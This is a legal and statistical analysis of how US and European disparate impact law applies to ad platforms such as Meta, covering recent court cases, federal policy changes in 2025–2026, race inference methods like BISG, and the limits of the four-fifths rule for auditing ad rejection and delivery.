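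Editorial freedom also does not protect every choice about where an ad appears. Newspapers once printed job ads in separate columns for men and women. In *Pittsburgh Press Co. v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a newspaper stop, because the columns furthered illegal discrimination by employers. Software that shows an ad for mechanics almost entirely to men has a similar result, even without columns labelled by sex.

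The two defences are also hard to combine, because a platform would have to argue that the content is someone else's under Section 230 and that its selection of that content is its own expression under the First Amendment. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not cover them. The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in 2025, in a case about Facebook's algorithm. The Supreme Court will probably have to settle the question.

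### Three cases against Meta

In *Vargas v. Facebook*, Rosemarie Vargas and other users sued under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that Facebook's advertising tools let landlords exclude people by characteristics such as sex, ethnicity and family status. Vargas, a disabled single mother of Hispanic descent, had searched for housing alongside a white friend, who saw more ads in the areas Vargas wanted. A district judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in June 2023. It held that Vargas had described a real injury and that Section 230 did not apply because Facebook had built the categories and the tools for using them. The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind later judges.

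Not every court accepts that missing an ad is an injury. In *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025), an older woman sued property managers for aiming Facebook rental ads at younger users. The Fourth Circuit held that she lacked standing because she had not shown that the targeting harmed her personally. A federal claim based on group statistics could also be dismissed for lack of standing before a court examined the statistics.

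*Liapes v. Facebook* concerned insurance, which the federal statutes barely cover. Samantha Liapes, who was 48, wanted to learn about insurance through Facebook ads, but she could not see several life insurance ads because of her age or gender, according to the ACLU's *California's Court of Appeals Rules That Meta Can't Evade Liability*. She sued under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, a California law that guarantees equal service in all business establishments. California courts generally require proof of intentional discrimination under the Act. The Court of Appeal let her case proceed in 2023 because she had alleged that Facebook knowingly used age and gender to decide who saw the ads. It also rejected the Section 230 defence, and California's Supreme Court declined to review the decision. A victory for Liapes would show that Facebook used characteristics it should have ignored, but it would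 not establish how large a gap between groups is too large.

The third case comes closest to using disparate impact for ad delivery. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, sued Meta in February 2025, alleging racial discrimination in access to college opportunities (*ERC v. Meta Complaint*, 2025). The centre says Meta steered for-profit college ads towards Black users and ads for public and nonprofit colleges towards white users. *Behind the Scenes* explains the centre's concern that students at for-profit colleges, especially Black students, often end up with high debts and lower salaries.

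College ads are outside the four federal statutes, so the centre brought a consumer protection claim that relies on the D.C. Human Rights Act. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* sets out the argument that Facebook and Instagram are public accommodations and that useful ads are part of the service they provide. Under this argument, Meta gives users of one race a worse service if it sends the better ads to users of another.

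Meta asked the court to dismiss the claim in April 2025, arguing that the centre had no case under local law and that Section 230 protected the company anyway. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court rejected the request in full in the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. Brookings reports that Meta's conduct, if proven, would amount to both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

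This ruling goes further than *Vargas* or *Liapes* because Judge Williams accepted that a platform's own delivery choices can have an unlawful disparate impact, even for ads unrelated to jobs, housing or credit. But it comes from a trial court and doesn't bind judges elsewhere. The court was also deciding a motion to dismiss, where it had to assume the plaintiff's facts were true, so it didn't need to decide how to measure the disparity. None of the three rulings found Meta liable.

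A later decision may make it harder for Meta to end such cases early. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal in litigation over harm to children. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026) notes that the judges also refused to delay the trial. They held that Section 230 "provides a defense to liability" but not "immunity from suit". In federal courts in the western states, a platform that first raises this defence and loses will therefore usually have to wait until the case ends to appeal.

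### The federal retreat

Facebook users and a civil rights group brought the three discrimination cases against Meta. The federal government settled its own case against the company over housing ads in 2022, but has since turned against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate the theory "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority. It also directed the Attorney General to repeal regulations that relied on the theory and to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws.

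In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids recipients of federal money to discriminate by race, colour or national origin. It reasoned that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that Congress added disparate impact to Title VII in 1991 but never to Title VI. In March 2026 the Labor Department sent the White House a rule that would cut back its antidiscrimination regulations for grant programmes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026). The Education Department dropped its disparate impact standard for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

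None of this affects ad platforms much, since few people would sue Meta as a recipient of federal grants. The Federal Trade Commission matters more because it polices unfair business practices across most of the economy. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency has also given up disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect make companies base decisions on race.

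The housing and credit regulators also moved to drop the theory. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to amend Regulation B so that it would no longer recognise disparate impact. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to delete its disparate impact regulation and leave the standard to the courts. The credit change could have a greater effect, because tenants can rely on the Supreme Court's ruling in *Inclusive Communities* whatever the housing department does. Borrowers have no such ruling and depend on the regulation and lower court decisions.

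### The opinion of 9 June 2026

Title VII was the hardest target, because Congress had written disparate impact into the statute. The chair of the EEOC asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether those provisions were constitutional as the commission interpreted them. The office replied on 9 June 2026 that they were not, and made three corrections:

1. An employer's justification need only be that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job related unless they have no plausible connection to the work.
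2. The plaintiff must show, from the first court filing onwards, that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
3. The plaintiff must prove that a specific alternative would have less impact and work equally well, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, that is not enough.

Few challenges to ad delivery would survive these tests. Meta could defend its estimated action rates as a helpful way to find people who will click. The plaintiff would have to separate the effect of those estimates from the effects of rival advertisers' bids and users' habits, then design a system that reduced the skew without losing clicks or money.

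The office's constitutional argument is that employers who fear a lawsuit over their figures will start to hire by race to correct them, as New Haven did when it threw out its firefighters' exam results. The government may not discriminate by race, so the office argues that it may not pressure employers to do so either. This is a serious objection to the four-fifths rule in particular, because its published cut-off gives employers a number to aim for. The Supreme Court expressed a similar fear of quotas in *Inclusive Communities*.

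The office's solution goes much further than the Court's. It would keep disparate impact only as a tool for detecting probable intent, an idea from Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*. That is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose. The office acknowledges this but replies that there was at least a serious risk of discriminatory intent, since Duke Power had introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. "Business necessity" is also hard to read as mere convenience. The office cites an 1819 Supreme Court decision that read "necessary" in the Constitution that loosely, but the word need not mean the same in a modern employment statute.

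The office excluded age discrimination from its opinion because the Constitution does not treat age as it treats race. It also accepted that statistics may still serve as evidence of intent. Even on the office's view, then, an auditor's ratio could support a claim, but only by helping to show that the company meant to discriminate.

### Does the four-fifths rule still stand?

The EEOC had already stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. Five days before the opinion, it adopted an enforcement plan that gives priority to intentional discrimination, the National Law Review reports. It then withdrew its guidance on affirmative action at the end of June and voted in the autumn to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records. One of the agencies' examples of an impact that the four-fifths ratio misses concerns such records. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules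 for the federal civil service, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* says this has limited effect on private employers.

The four-fifths rule is part of the Guidelines, which the EEOC plans to rescind in two steps. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that one rule would withdraw the commission's interpretations, including its advice on how to validate a test. The commission listed this as a final rule that would be published in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, without public comment. A separate proposal, which does require public comment, would end the duty to keep the records that employers use to calculate selection rates.

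The rescission had reached the White House for review by October 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described the commission as "close to nixing" the Guidelines, which were then still in force. A White House review usually comes just before publication, so the rule will probably soon cease to be EEOC policy.

Even a final rescission by the EEOC would not remove every official copy of the Guidelines. The EEOC has said its action would not affect how the other agencies that issued the Guidelines interpret and apply them. The eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) shows that the Labor Department's version was still in title 41 of the Code of Federal Regulations on 16 June 2026. That version may have little practical force because it rests partly on an executive order about federal contractors that President Trump revoked in 2025.

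### What private plaintiffs can still do

Former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply to the Office of Legal Counsel on 1 July 2026. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, so it was never only about motive. They also say that no other justice joined the Scalia concurrence, and that the office relies too heavily on a 2026 ruling about racially drawn voting districts, which has little to do with hiring. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises these arguments.

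The group also calls disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that lead employers to check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers. On the office's reading, an employer with an untested hiring model could just assert that the model is useful. The former leaders are right that this removes much of the reason to test, because a company that need only offer a plausible explanation does not have to gather evidence that its system measures something relevant.

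Both sides agree that the statute has not changed. A worker can still file a charge with the EEOC, obtain a notice of the right to sue and bring a disparate impact case in federal court, even if the commission does not pursue the charge. The judge will apply Title VII and earlier rulings, and may find the office's opinion persuasive but need not follow it. Crowell & Moring expects employers to start using the opinion's arguments in their defence.

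Without the Guidelines, plaintiffs could still prove a disparity, because most courts already prefer significance tests to the four-fifths rule. Employers may lose more, because the Guidelines gave them an accepted method of showing that a test is job related, which the National Law Review describes as a safe harbour. Courts may still treat that method as persuasive, but employers could no longer count on it if the Guidelines were gone.

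Private plaintiffs cannot fully replace a federal agency. In a disparate impact case under Title VII, they can recover lost pay and legal fees and obtain an order to change the practice, but they cannot recover punitive damages or damages for distress. They must also pay for the statistical work themselves, which would be expensive in an investigation of Meta's delivery system. The lost pay of someone who never saw a job ad is also almost impossible to calculate.

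### State law

Several states have moved in the opposite direction. California's employment law recognises disparate impact, and regulations in force since October 2025 apply that law to automated decision systems. The regulations list directing job ads to targeted groups as an example of what such a system might do. No other rule among these states comes as close to naming ad delivery, although the most obvious defendant is still an employer. California's employment regulations also adopted the federal Guidelines by reference long ago, so the four-fifths rule may survive there after the EEOC abandons it.

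New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025 that cover employment, housing, credit, contracts and public accommodations. The rules on contracts and public accommodations could matter to ad platforms, because an advertiser might challenge a rejected contract, and a user an unequal service, without either having to prove intent. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in recruitment or hiring.

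States are also preserving the data needed for such claims. The EEOC has proposed to end the annual reports in which larger employers count their staff by job, race and sex. Colorado has specified that employers' reports to the state must use the federal format as it stood on 1 March 2026, according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*. However, these figures describe workforces, and nobody requires platforms to publish comparable figures on who sees their ads.

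### European decisions on Meta's job ads

European Union law has a similar doctrine called indirect discrimination. A neutral practice is unlawful if it puts people of one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Comparable rules cover other characteristics, including race. EU legislation has no equivalent of the 0.80 threshold, so a court or equality body judges the disadvantage from the evidence in each case.

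Two national bodies have applied the doctrine to job ads on Facebook. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that Meta's ad algorithm discriminated by sex, and France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, reached a similar conclusion that October. Both acted on complaints supported by test ads from Global Witness, a campaign group. Although neither body can compel Meta to change its system, both examined evidence of how Meta had delivered particular ads and found discrimination. The US rulings in *Vargas*, *Liapes* and *Equal Rights Center* decided only that the plaintiffs could try to prove it.

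## Who is the applicant when a platform judges an ad?

Even where a law applies to the platform, someone has to calculate the selection rates. This is simple in hiring, because each applicant is one person who either gets the job or doesn't. Ad platforms have no obvious equivalent of the applicant. In ad enforcement, it could be the advertiser, the ad or the community the ad serves. In ad delivery, it is the eligible user. The auditor has to choose which of these to count, and that choice can determine whether the system passes.

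### Advertisers, ads and communities

In this invented month of submissions, one retailer accounts for half of the 400 ads.

| Advertisers | Ads submitted | Ads approved | Whom the ads serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 large Black-owned retailer | 200 | 190 | General public |
| 20 small Black-owned firms | 100 (5 each) | 60 (3 each) | Black neighbourhoods |
| 20 small white-owned firms | 100 (5 each) | 90 (4 or 5 each) | General public |

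An auditor could calculate at least four impact ratios from it.

| What the auditor compares | Black-owned or Black-serving | Comparison group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ads approved, by owner | 83% | 90% | 0.93 |
| Average approval rate per advertiser | 62% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Share of advertisers with any ad approved | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Share of ads approved, by community served | 60% | 93% | 0.64 |

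The platform's decisions are the same in every row, but the system passes if the auditor counts ads and fails if the auditor counts each advertiser once. When ads are counted, the retailer's 190 approvals outweigh the small firms' rejections.

A large advertiser can distort the significance test as well. The usual formula assumes that decisions are independent, but 200 ads that differ only in price or picture may in effect receive a single decision.

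The advertiser is the closest match to a job applicant, because it asks to run an ad and is harmed by a refusal. Section 1981 also protects its right to make contracts. But a company has no race, so an auditor must go by the race of its owners, staff or customers, which may differ. The community the ads serve also has a claim to be counted, because if a platform rejects a clinic's ads for sickle cell screening, the clinic loses some business and a patient may miss a diagnosis. An auditor who cares about both harms needs a ratio for each group, and should name the main one before seeing the data. Otherwise the auditor could too easily pick the one that gives the desired answer.

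### What counts as being selected

In hiring, the favourable outcome is usually a job offer. An advertiser might care about approval at the first attempt, approval after an appeal, how long approval takes, or whether the ad can run without a label the advertiser did not request.

Suppose a platform initially approves 70 of 100 ads from one group and 90 of 100 from another, a ratio of 0.78. Half of the rejected ads in each group then win on appeal, which raises the totals to 85 and 95 and the ratio to 0.89. The system therefore fails the four-fifths rule on first decisions but passes it on final ones. Final decisions may be the fairer measure for a shop that sells shoes all year, but they are useless for a political campaign whose ad is approved the day after the election.

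To apply the four-fifths rule to time to approval, an auditor has to turn it into a yes-or-no outcome, perhaps by counting ads approved within 24 hours. A limit of 48 hours could give a different ratio.

Required labels are harder to classify as a burden or a benefit. Imana and colleagues describe how Meta checks whether ads concern housing, jobs or credit and refuses to run those that lack the matching label. The label restricts the advertiser's choice of audience, but it also triggers the system Meta built to reduce skewed delivery. It can therefore burden the advertiser while benefiting people the ad might otherwise have missed.

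In ad delivery, the favourable outcome is normally seeing the ad, which makes sense for a good job but not for every product. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, treated it as a harm when Meta showed ads for for-profit colleges to relatively more Black users. The Equal Rights Center sued over the same concern. If such an ad reached 20% of Black users and 10% of white users, white users would have a ratio of 0.50 and count as the disadvantaged group under a mechanical four-fifths test.

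### Who belongs in the pool

A selection rate also needs a denominator, the total number of applicants. Platforms have records of everyone who submitted an ad, but not of advertisers who never submitted one because they expected a rejection.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar gap in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a challenge to Alabama's minimum height and weight requirements for prison guards. The state objected that the plaintiff relied on national statistics instead of figures for actual applicants. The Court accepted the national statistics, reasoning that people who know they do not meet the requirements may not apply. Under those statistics, the requirements excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men.

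Suppose 200 Black-owned and 200 white-owned firms want to advertise health products. All the white-owned firms submit an ad, and 180 get approval. Half of the Black-owned firms don't bother, and 90 of the 100 that do submit get approval. Among submitted ads, both groups have a 90% approval rate, so the ratio is 1.00. Among firms that wanted to advertise, 45% of Black-owned firms and 90% of white-owned firms got approval, a ratio of 0.50. The platform can calculate only the first ratio from its records, because the second would require a survey of would-be advertisers, and firms that have given up may be hard to find. Suspended accounts cause a similar problem, since a suspended advertiser submits no more ads and so gets no more rejections.

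The pool can also be too broad, as the dispute over city teachers in *Hazelwood* illustrates. Watkins and colleagues note that some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. For an ad platform, "all businesses in the United States" would be too broad in most cases, because few of them want to buy ads there.

In ad delivery, the settlement between Meta and the Justice Department defines the pool as users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. An outside auditor cannot observe this group directly. When Imana and colleagues gave Meta lists with equal numbers of Black and white people, Meta matched only some of the names to accounts, and the matched audience was about 43% Black and 57% white. If Meta had then shown an ad to one in ten matched users of each race, an auditor who divided by the original list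 would have found a ratio of 0.43 ÷ 0.57, or 0.75. That ratio falls below the four-fifths threshold only because Meta matched fewer Black people than white people to accounts.

Paired-ad audits avoid this problem. Both ads target the same audience, so the auditor can compare the Black share of each ad's viewers. The comparison shows whether the platform treats the two ads differently, but it does not produce an impact ratio for either ad.

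### Measuring race when nobody recorded it

The auditor must also know which group each candidate belongs to. Many platforms do not ask users for their race, partly because of privacy and the risk of misuse. Regulation B also generally bars lenders from asking about race outside mortgages. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US financial firms test for discrimination. One lawyer said that a firm with no duty to test could increase its legal risk by testing. Many firms also keep race data away from the people who build their models, for fear that using it would count as disparate treatment.

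A system without a field for race can still sort people by it. Facebook removed its options for targeting by ethnicity and political affiliation, but other interests still worked as substitutes. Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* by using lists of people of a single race or party to measure how common each interest was in each group. The users Facebook labeled as interested in the film *The Breakfast Club* were mostly Black. The researchers suspect that Facebook had confused the film with a radio show of the same name. The label was probably wrong, but an advertiser could still use it to reach or exclude Black users.

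The most direct way to learn someone's demographic group is to ask them. Meta relies on users' self-reported sex, and LinkedIn invites members to share demographic details. But people who answer may differ from those who don't, and outside auditors cannot see the answers.

Auditors often use voter files instead, because a few states publish voters' race. For the education study, Imana and colleagues built ad audiences from Black voters in one set of North Carolina media regions and white voters in another. Meta reports the region of an ad's viewers but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from region. They then swapped the regions and ran the ads again, in case people in the two areas used Facebook differently. The method works only in states that publish voters' race, and only for registered voters.

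Elsewhere, the usual tool is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and address. It starts with the racial make-up of people with that surname, then adjusts for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ sum of the same product over all races

P(race | surname) is the share of people with a given surname who are of a given race. P(place | race) is the share of people of that race who live in a given place. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to address.

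Suppose 50% of people with a certain surname are Black, 45% are white and 5% are of other races. One of them lives in a district that is home to 20 of every 100,000 Black Americans, 5 of every 100,000 white Americans and 10 of every 100,000 others. Multiplying each surname share by the matching district figure gives 0.50 × 20 = 10, 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which add up to 12.75. The estimated probability that this person is Black is 10 ÷ 12.75, or 78%. A cousin with the same surname lives in a district where the figures are 5, 15 and 10. The products are now 2.5, 6.75 and 0.5, so the cousin has an estimated 26% probability of being Black and 69% of being white. An auditor who assigns each person the race with a probability above 50% would classify the first person as Black and the cousin as white, regardless of how they identify themselves.

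Meta uses that 50% threshold when it measures delivery by race. Guidehouse, the firm that checks its figures, accepted the threshold as best practice but noted that it could affect the results. The labelling errors can be large. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they already knew. At the 50% threshold, about 47% of the people BISG labelled Black were white and another 3% were of other races. About 14% of those it labelled white were Black. A 70% threshold reduced the 47% to 38%, but stricter thresholds leave more people unlabelled.

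Errors of this size can push a failing ratio above the cut-off. Suppose a platform approves 60% of ads from Black advertisers and 90% from everyone else, a ratio of 0.67. If BISG's error rates are the same as in North Carolina, half of the advertisers it labels Black are not Black, so that group's measured approval rate is 75%. The group it labels white is about 14% Black, so its measured approval rate is about 86%. The measured ratio is therefore 0.87, which is high enough for the system to pass.

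The same blurring weakens tests of ad delivery. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, Imana and colleagues found that BISG could hide skews that a test with true race would have caught, including some in which Black users were only about 60% as likely as white users to see an ad. A correction based on known error rates let the test detect these skews, but it needs error rates for the specific audience and has so far worked only on simulated ads. A study of Uber users by Rieke and colleagues found that inferred race could overstate disparities as well as understate them, though it might still show which group was worse off.

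For ad enforcement there is a more basic difficulty. BISG needs a surname and a home address, and a company has neither.

### What would justify an ad policy?

At the second step, Title VII requires a practice to be job related, which makes little sense for an advertising policy. The housing and credit tests fit advertising better. The housing regulation requires a practice to be necessary for a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory" interest, and the credit regulation requires a legitimate business need (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024, *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*).

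In ad enforcement, a platform would have to justify both its policy and the tool that applies it. Meta's ban on ads that imply something about the reader's health has an obvious purpose, since such ads can exploit or frighten people who are ill. But a classifier that rejects any ad mentioning diabetes would also reject ads that imply nothing about the reader's health. To test whether the classifier detects violations, the platform could ask trained reviewers to judge a random sample of ads without seeing the classifier's scores, then check how well the judgments and scores agree. Duke Power had no comparable evidence for its tests.

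Past rejections would be poor evidence that a platform's classifier is unbiased, because they came from the platform's own reviewers and may contain the bias in question. A platform might still cite them to argue that its classifier rejects no more of a group's ads than it always has. One lender in the study by Black and colleagues makes a similar comparison, and considers a model low-risk if the gap in predicted defaults between racial groups is no wider than the gap in past defaults. The lender has better evidence, because borrowers default whether or not it expected them to.

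In ad delivery, the outcome depends on how broadly one defines the business need. If the aim is clicks, Meta can justify its estimates of who will click by showing that they are accurate. If the aim of a job ad is to inform people who could do the job, Meta would also have to show that clicking is related to being qualified. The second definition is closer to the purpose of employment law, but the Office of Legal Counsel's looser test would probably allow the first.

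The platform should provide the justification, because it writes the policy, trains the classifier and holds the data. In their study of college ads, Imana and colleagues argue that evidence of skewed delivery shifts the burden to Meta, but this holds only if a statute covers Meta's conduct. In a Title VII case against an employer over a job ad, the employer might have to defend a delivery model it has never seen.

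### Looking for a less discriminatory system

If the platform justifies its system, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. For ad enforcement, the obvious alternatives are a different rejection threshold, a retrained classifier and human review of borderline cases. In this invented comparison, the current system has a ratio of 0.78.

| Option | Violations caught | Approval, group A | Approval, group B | Impact ratio | Extra cost |
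|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 90% | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | None |
| Higher rejection threshold | 84% | 78% | 94% | 0.83 | None |
| Retrained classifier | 90% | 76% | 89% | 0.85 | One-off |
| Human review of borderline ads | 93% | 82% | 91% | 0.90 | $2 million a year |

All three alternatives would clear 0.80, but courts might not treat them alike. The higher threshold lets more violations through, so it fails if an alternative must be equally effective. Human review catches more violations but costs money. Black and colleagues' survey of the case law found that courts disagree about both effectiveness and cost. Some courts require equal effectiveness, while some regulators have accepted comparable effectiveness. Courts have allowed modest administrative costs but rejected expensive alternatives whose benefit was unclear. The retrained classifier has the strongest case. Any new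 threshold would also have to be the same for every group.

Outside advertising, plaintiffs suing State Farm over its automated claims processing ask in their complaint whether an equally valid method would reduce the discriminatory impact, according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025).

Retraining can help because many models are about equally accurate. Two classifiers may each judge 80 of 100 ads correctly but get a different 20 wrong, and one may make more of its mistakes on a single group. A developer can train many versions with different inputs, settings or random starting points and keep those that perform about as well as the original. The developer then picks the one with the smallest gap between groups and tests it on new data.

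Black and colleagues argue that the law should require companies to search for less discriminatory versions of a model before they deploy it, since they have the data and already compare many versions for accuracy. Their main example is Upstart, an online lending company that agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants, then tried every subset of the model's inputs and adjusted its settings. Several alternatives reduced the gap and kept performance within the margin of uncertainty in Upstart's own measure. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would make its model unacceptably less accurate, and declined to adopt it. The monitor's work took most of two years, with Upstart's cooperation.

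Such alternatives are harder to agree on than the Upstart case suggests. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, point out that a plaintiff can almost always devise a rule that looks better on the data in evidence. For example, the rule could achieve perfect accuracy on the company's old records by accepting exactly the right people, and eliminate disparity in the new ones by accepting everyone. No business could use such a rule, so Laufer and colleagues propose that a court ask whether the alternative can reasonably be expected to be as accurate on future cases, with a significantly smaller disparity.

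They also calculated when accuracy requires a gap in approval rates. They score a system by the share of good candidates it accepts, minus the share of bad ones multiplied by a weight for how harmful a bad acceptance is. Suppose two groups submit 500 ads each, and 90% of the first group's ads comply with the policy, compared with 80% of the second's. A perfect reviewer approves 450 ads from the first group and 400 from the second, and scores 1.00. Rejecting 50 compliant ads from the first group closes the gap and still leaves 800 of 850 compliant ads approved, for a score of 0.94. So any system that scores 0.94 or less has an alternative that is at least as good and has no gap. With a weight of 1, a classifier that approves 90% of compliant ads and 20% of violations scores only 0.70.

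This undermines the claim that reducing disparity always reduces accuracy, but the calculation depends on knowing which ads comply. In the example, the alternative with no gap also rejects 50 good ads without helping anyone in the other group, which few regulators would want.

In practice the gains may be small. Laufer and colleagues trained batches of 100 models on a public income data set and chose the model from each batch with the smallest gap on held-out data. With random forest models, the gap fell by about one percentage point on average and the utility score rose slightly. With decision trees, the gap fell by about 4.5 points. On a smaller credit data set, no reduction was statistically significant. The chosen random forest was the least discriminatory of its batch on new data only 37% of the time. A company that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later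 turns out to be fairer, and a court should not treat that alone as proof of wrongdoing.

A developer also needs to know when to stop searching. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the single least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, although a company with full information about the population can get very close. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) estimates, with high probability, the most that further retraining could achieve, so a developer can tell a court when more searching is unlikely to help. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) provides a statistical test of whether any better alternative exists. But a developer who keeps retraining one type of model may miss a better model of another type, so *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) extends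 the search across types, using mortgage lending as its example.

Few lenders search this thoroughly. Most of those in the study by Black and colleagues remove one input at a time and retrain. A few generate thousands of candidates and accept a 1% or 2% loss in performance, but many modelling teams refuse almost any loss. One interviewee said that a firm may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and asked why it cannot accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. In at least one firm, executives could reject an alternative and accept the legal risk.

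Lenders searched mainly because a bank examiner might visit, and less because they feared a lawsuit. Ad platforms have no equivalent examiner. Even for lenders, that pressure may be weakening, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has finalised its removal of disparate impact from Regulation B, although Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found disparate impact in the credit statute itself.

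Outsiders can't easily search for a better system. The simplest searches require the trained model or a large part of its training data, as *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains. An auditor who buys test ads has neither, and so may be able to show a disparity but not that a better system was available.

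## Would the rule catch unequal rejection of ads?

Even if the auditor counts ads and knows which group submitted each one, the four-fifths rule can still miss a severe disparity, because it compares approval rates. If a platform approves nearly every ad from each group, the ratio of those rates is close to 1, however unevenly the few rejections fall.

### Why a low rejection rate guarantees a pass

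A platform can fail the rule only if it rejects more than 20% of some group's ads. To see why, let *r* be a group's rejection rate and *r_low* the lowest rejection rate of any group. The group with the lowest rejection rate also has the highest approval rate, so for any group *g*:

impact ratio of *g* = (1 − *r_g*) ÷ (1 − *r_low*)

If *r_g* is 0.20 or less, the top of the fraction is at least 0.80. The bottom cannot exceed 1, so the ratio is at least 0.80 and the group passes. A platform could reject 20% of Black advertisers' ads and none of anyone else's and still meet the standard.

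The limit is even looser if the platform also rejects some of the other group's ads. Rearranging the formula, a group fails only if:

*r_g* > 0.20 + 0.80 × *r_low*

| Lowest group's rejection rate | Another group fails above | Rejection ratio at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% | Infinite |
| 1% | 20.8% | 20.8 |
| 4% | 23.2% | 5.8 |
| 10% | 28.0% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 36.0% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 60.0% | 1.2 |

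A platform that rejects 4% of white-owned firms' ads could reject Black-owned firms' ads nearly six times as often and still pass the four-fifths rule. The rule becomes strict only when the platform rejects a large share of all ads, as employers usually do with job applicants.

Boston's hair test could not have failed the four-fifths rule, for the same reason. Califano and Kappelman report that the trial judge thought the question was "not even close". But so few employees tested positive that the ratio would have been above 0.95 in every year even if all of those employees had been Black. The Guidelines let an agency look past a passing ratio, as the agencies said they would for arrest records, but a fixed pass mark has no such exception.

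### Measuring rejections instead

The result reverses if the auditor divides rejection rates instead of approval rates. If a platform rejects 4% of one group's ads and 8% of another's, the impact ratio is 0.92 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.96, well above the 0.80 needed to pass. The rejection ratio is 2.0, and the platform fails by a wide margin because the natural cut-off for that ratio is the reciprocal of 0.80, or 1.25.

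Both calculations are correct, and they can differ by any amount. Thomas (2009) reproduces a textbook example of five sets of hiring figures that all have an impact ratio of exactly 0.80 but very different rejection rates. In the Boston case, the two sides argued over the same choice of description. The First Circuit observed that the 2003 results could be described as a difference of one percentage point or as Black employees being five times as likely to test positive, and it found both descriptions unhelpful.

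Statisticians have two other common ways to compare rates. The risk difference subtracts one rejection rate from the other. The odds ratio compares odds, meaning rejections divided by approvals:

odds ratio = ( *r_g* ÷ (1 − *r_g*) ) ÷ ( *r_low* ÷ (1 − *r_low*) )

The risk difference and the odds ratio give the same size of disparity whether the auditor starts from approvals or rejections. Switching from approvals to rejections changes only the sign of the risk difference and turns the odds ratio into its reciprocal, so an odds ratio of 2 becomes one half.

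An invented classifier shows how the four measures behave. It scores each ad by its likelihood of breaking a policy and rejects every ad that scores above a threshold. The scores of groups A and B follow bell curves of the same width, but B's average is half a standard deviation higher. The platform tries four thresholds, from lenient to strict.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above A's average | Rejected, A | Rejected, B | Impact ratio | Rejection ratio | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
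|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 0.95 | 2.9 | 4.4 points | 3.1 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 0.82 | 1.9 | 15.0 points | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 50.0% | 0.72 | 1.6 | 19.1 points | 2.2 |
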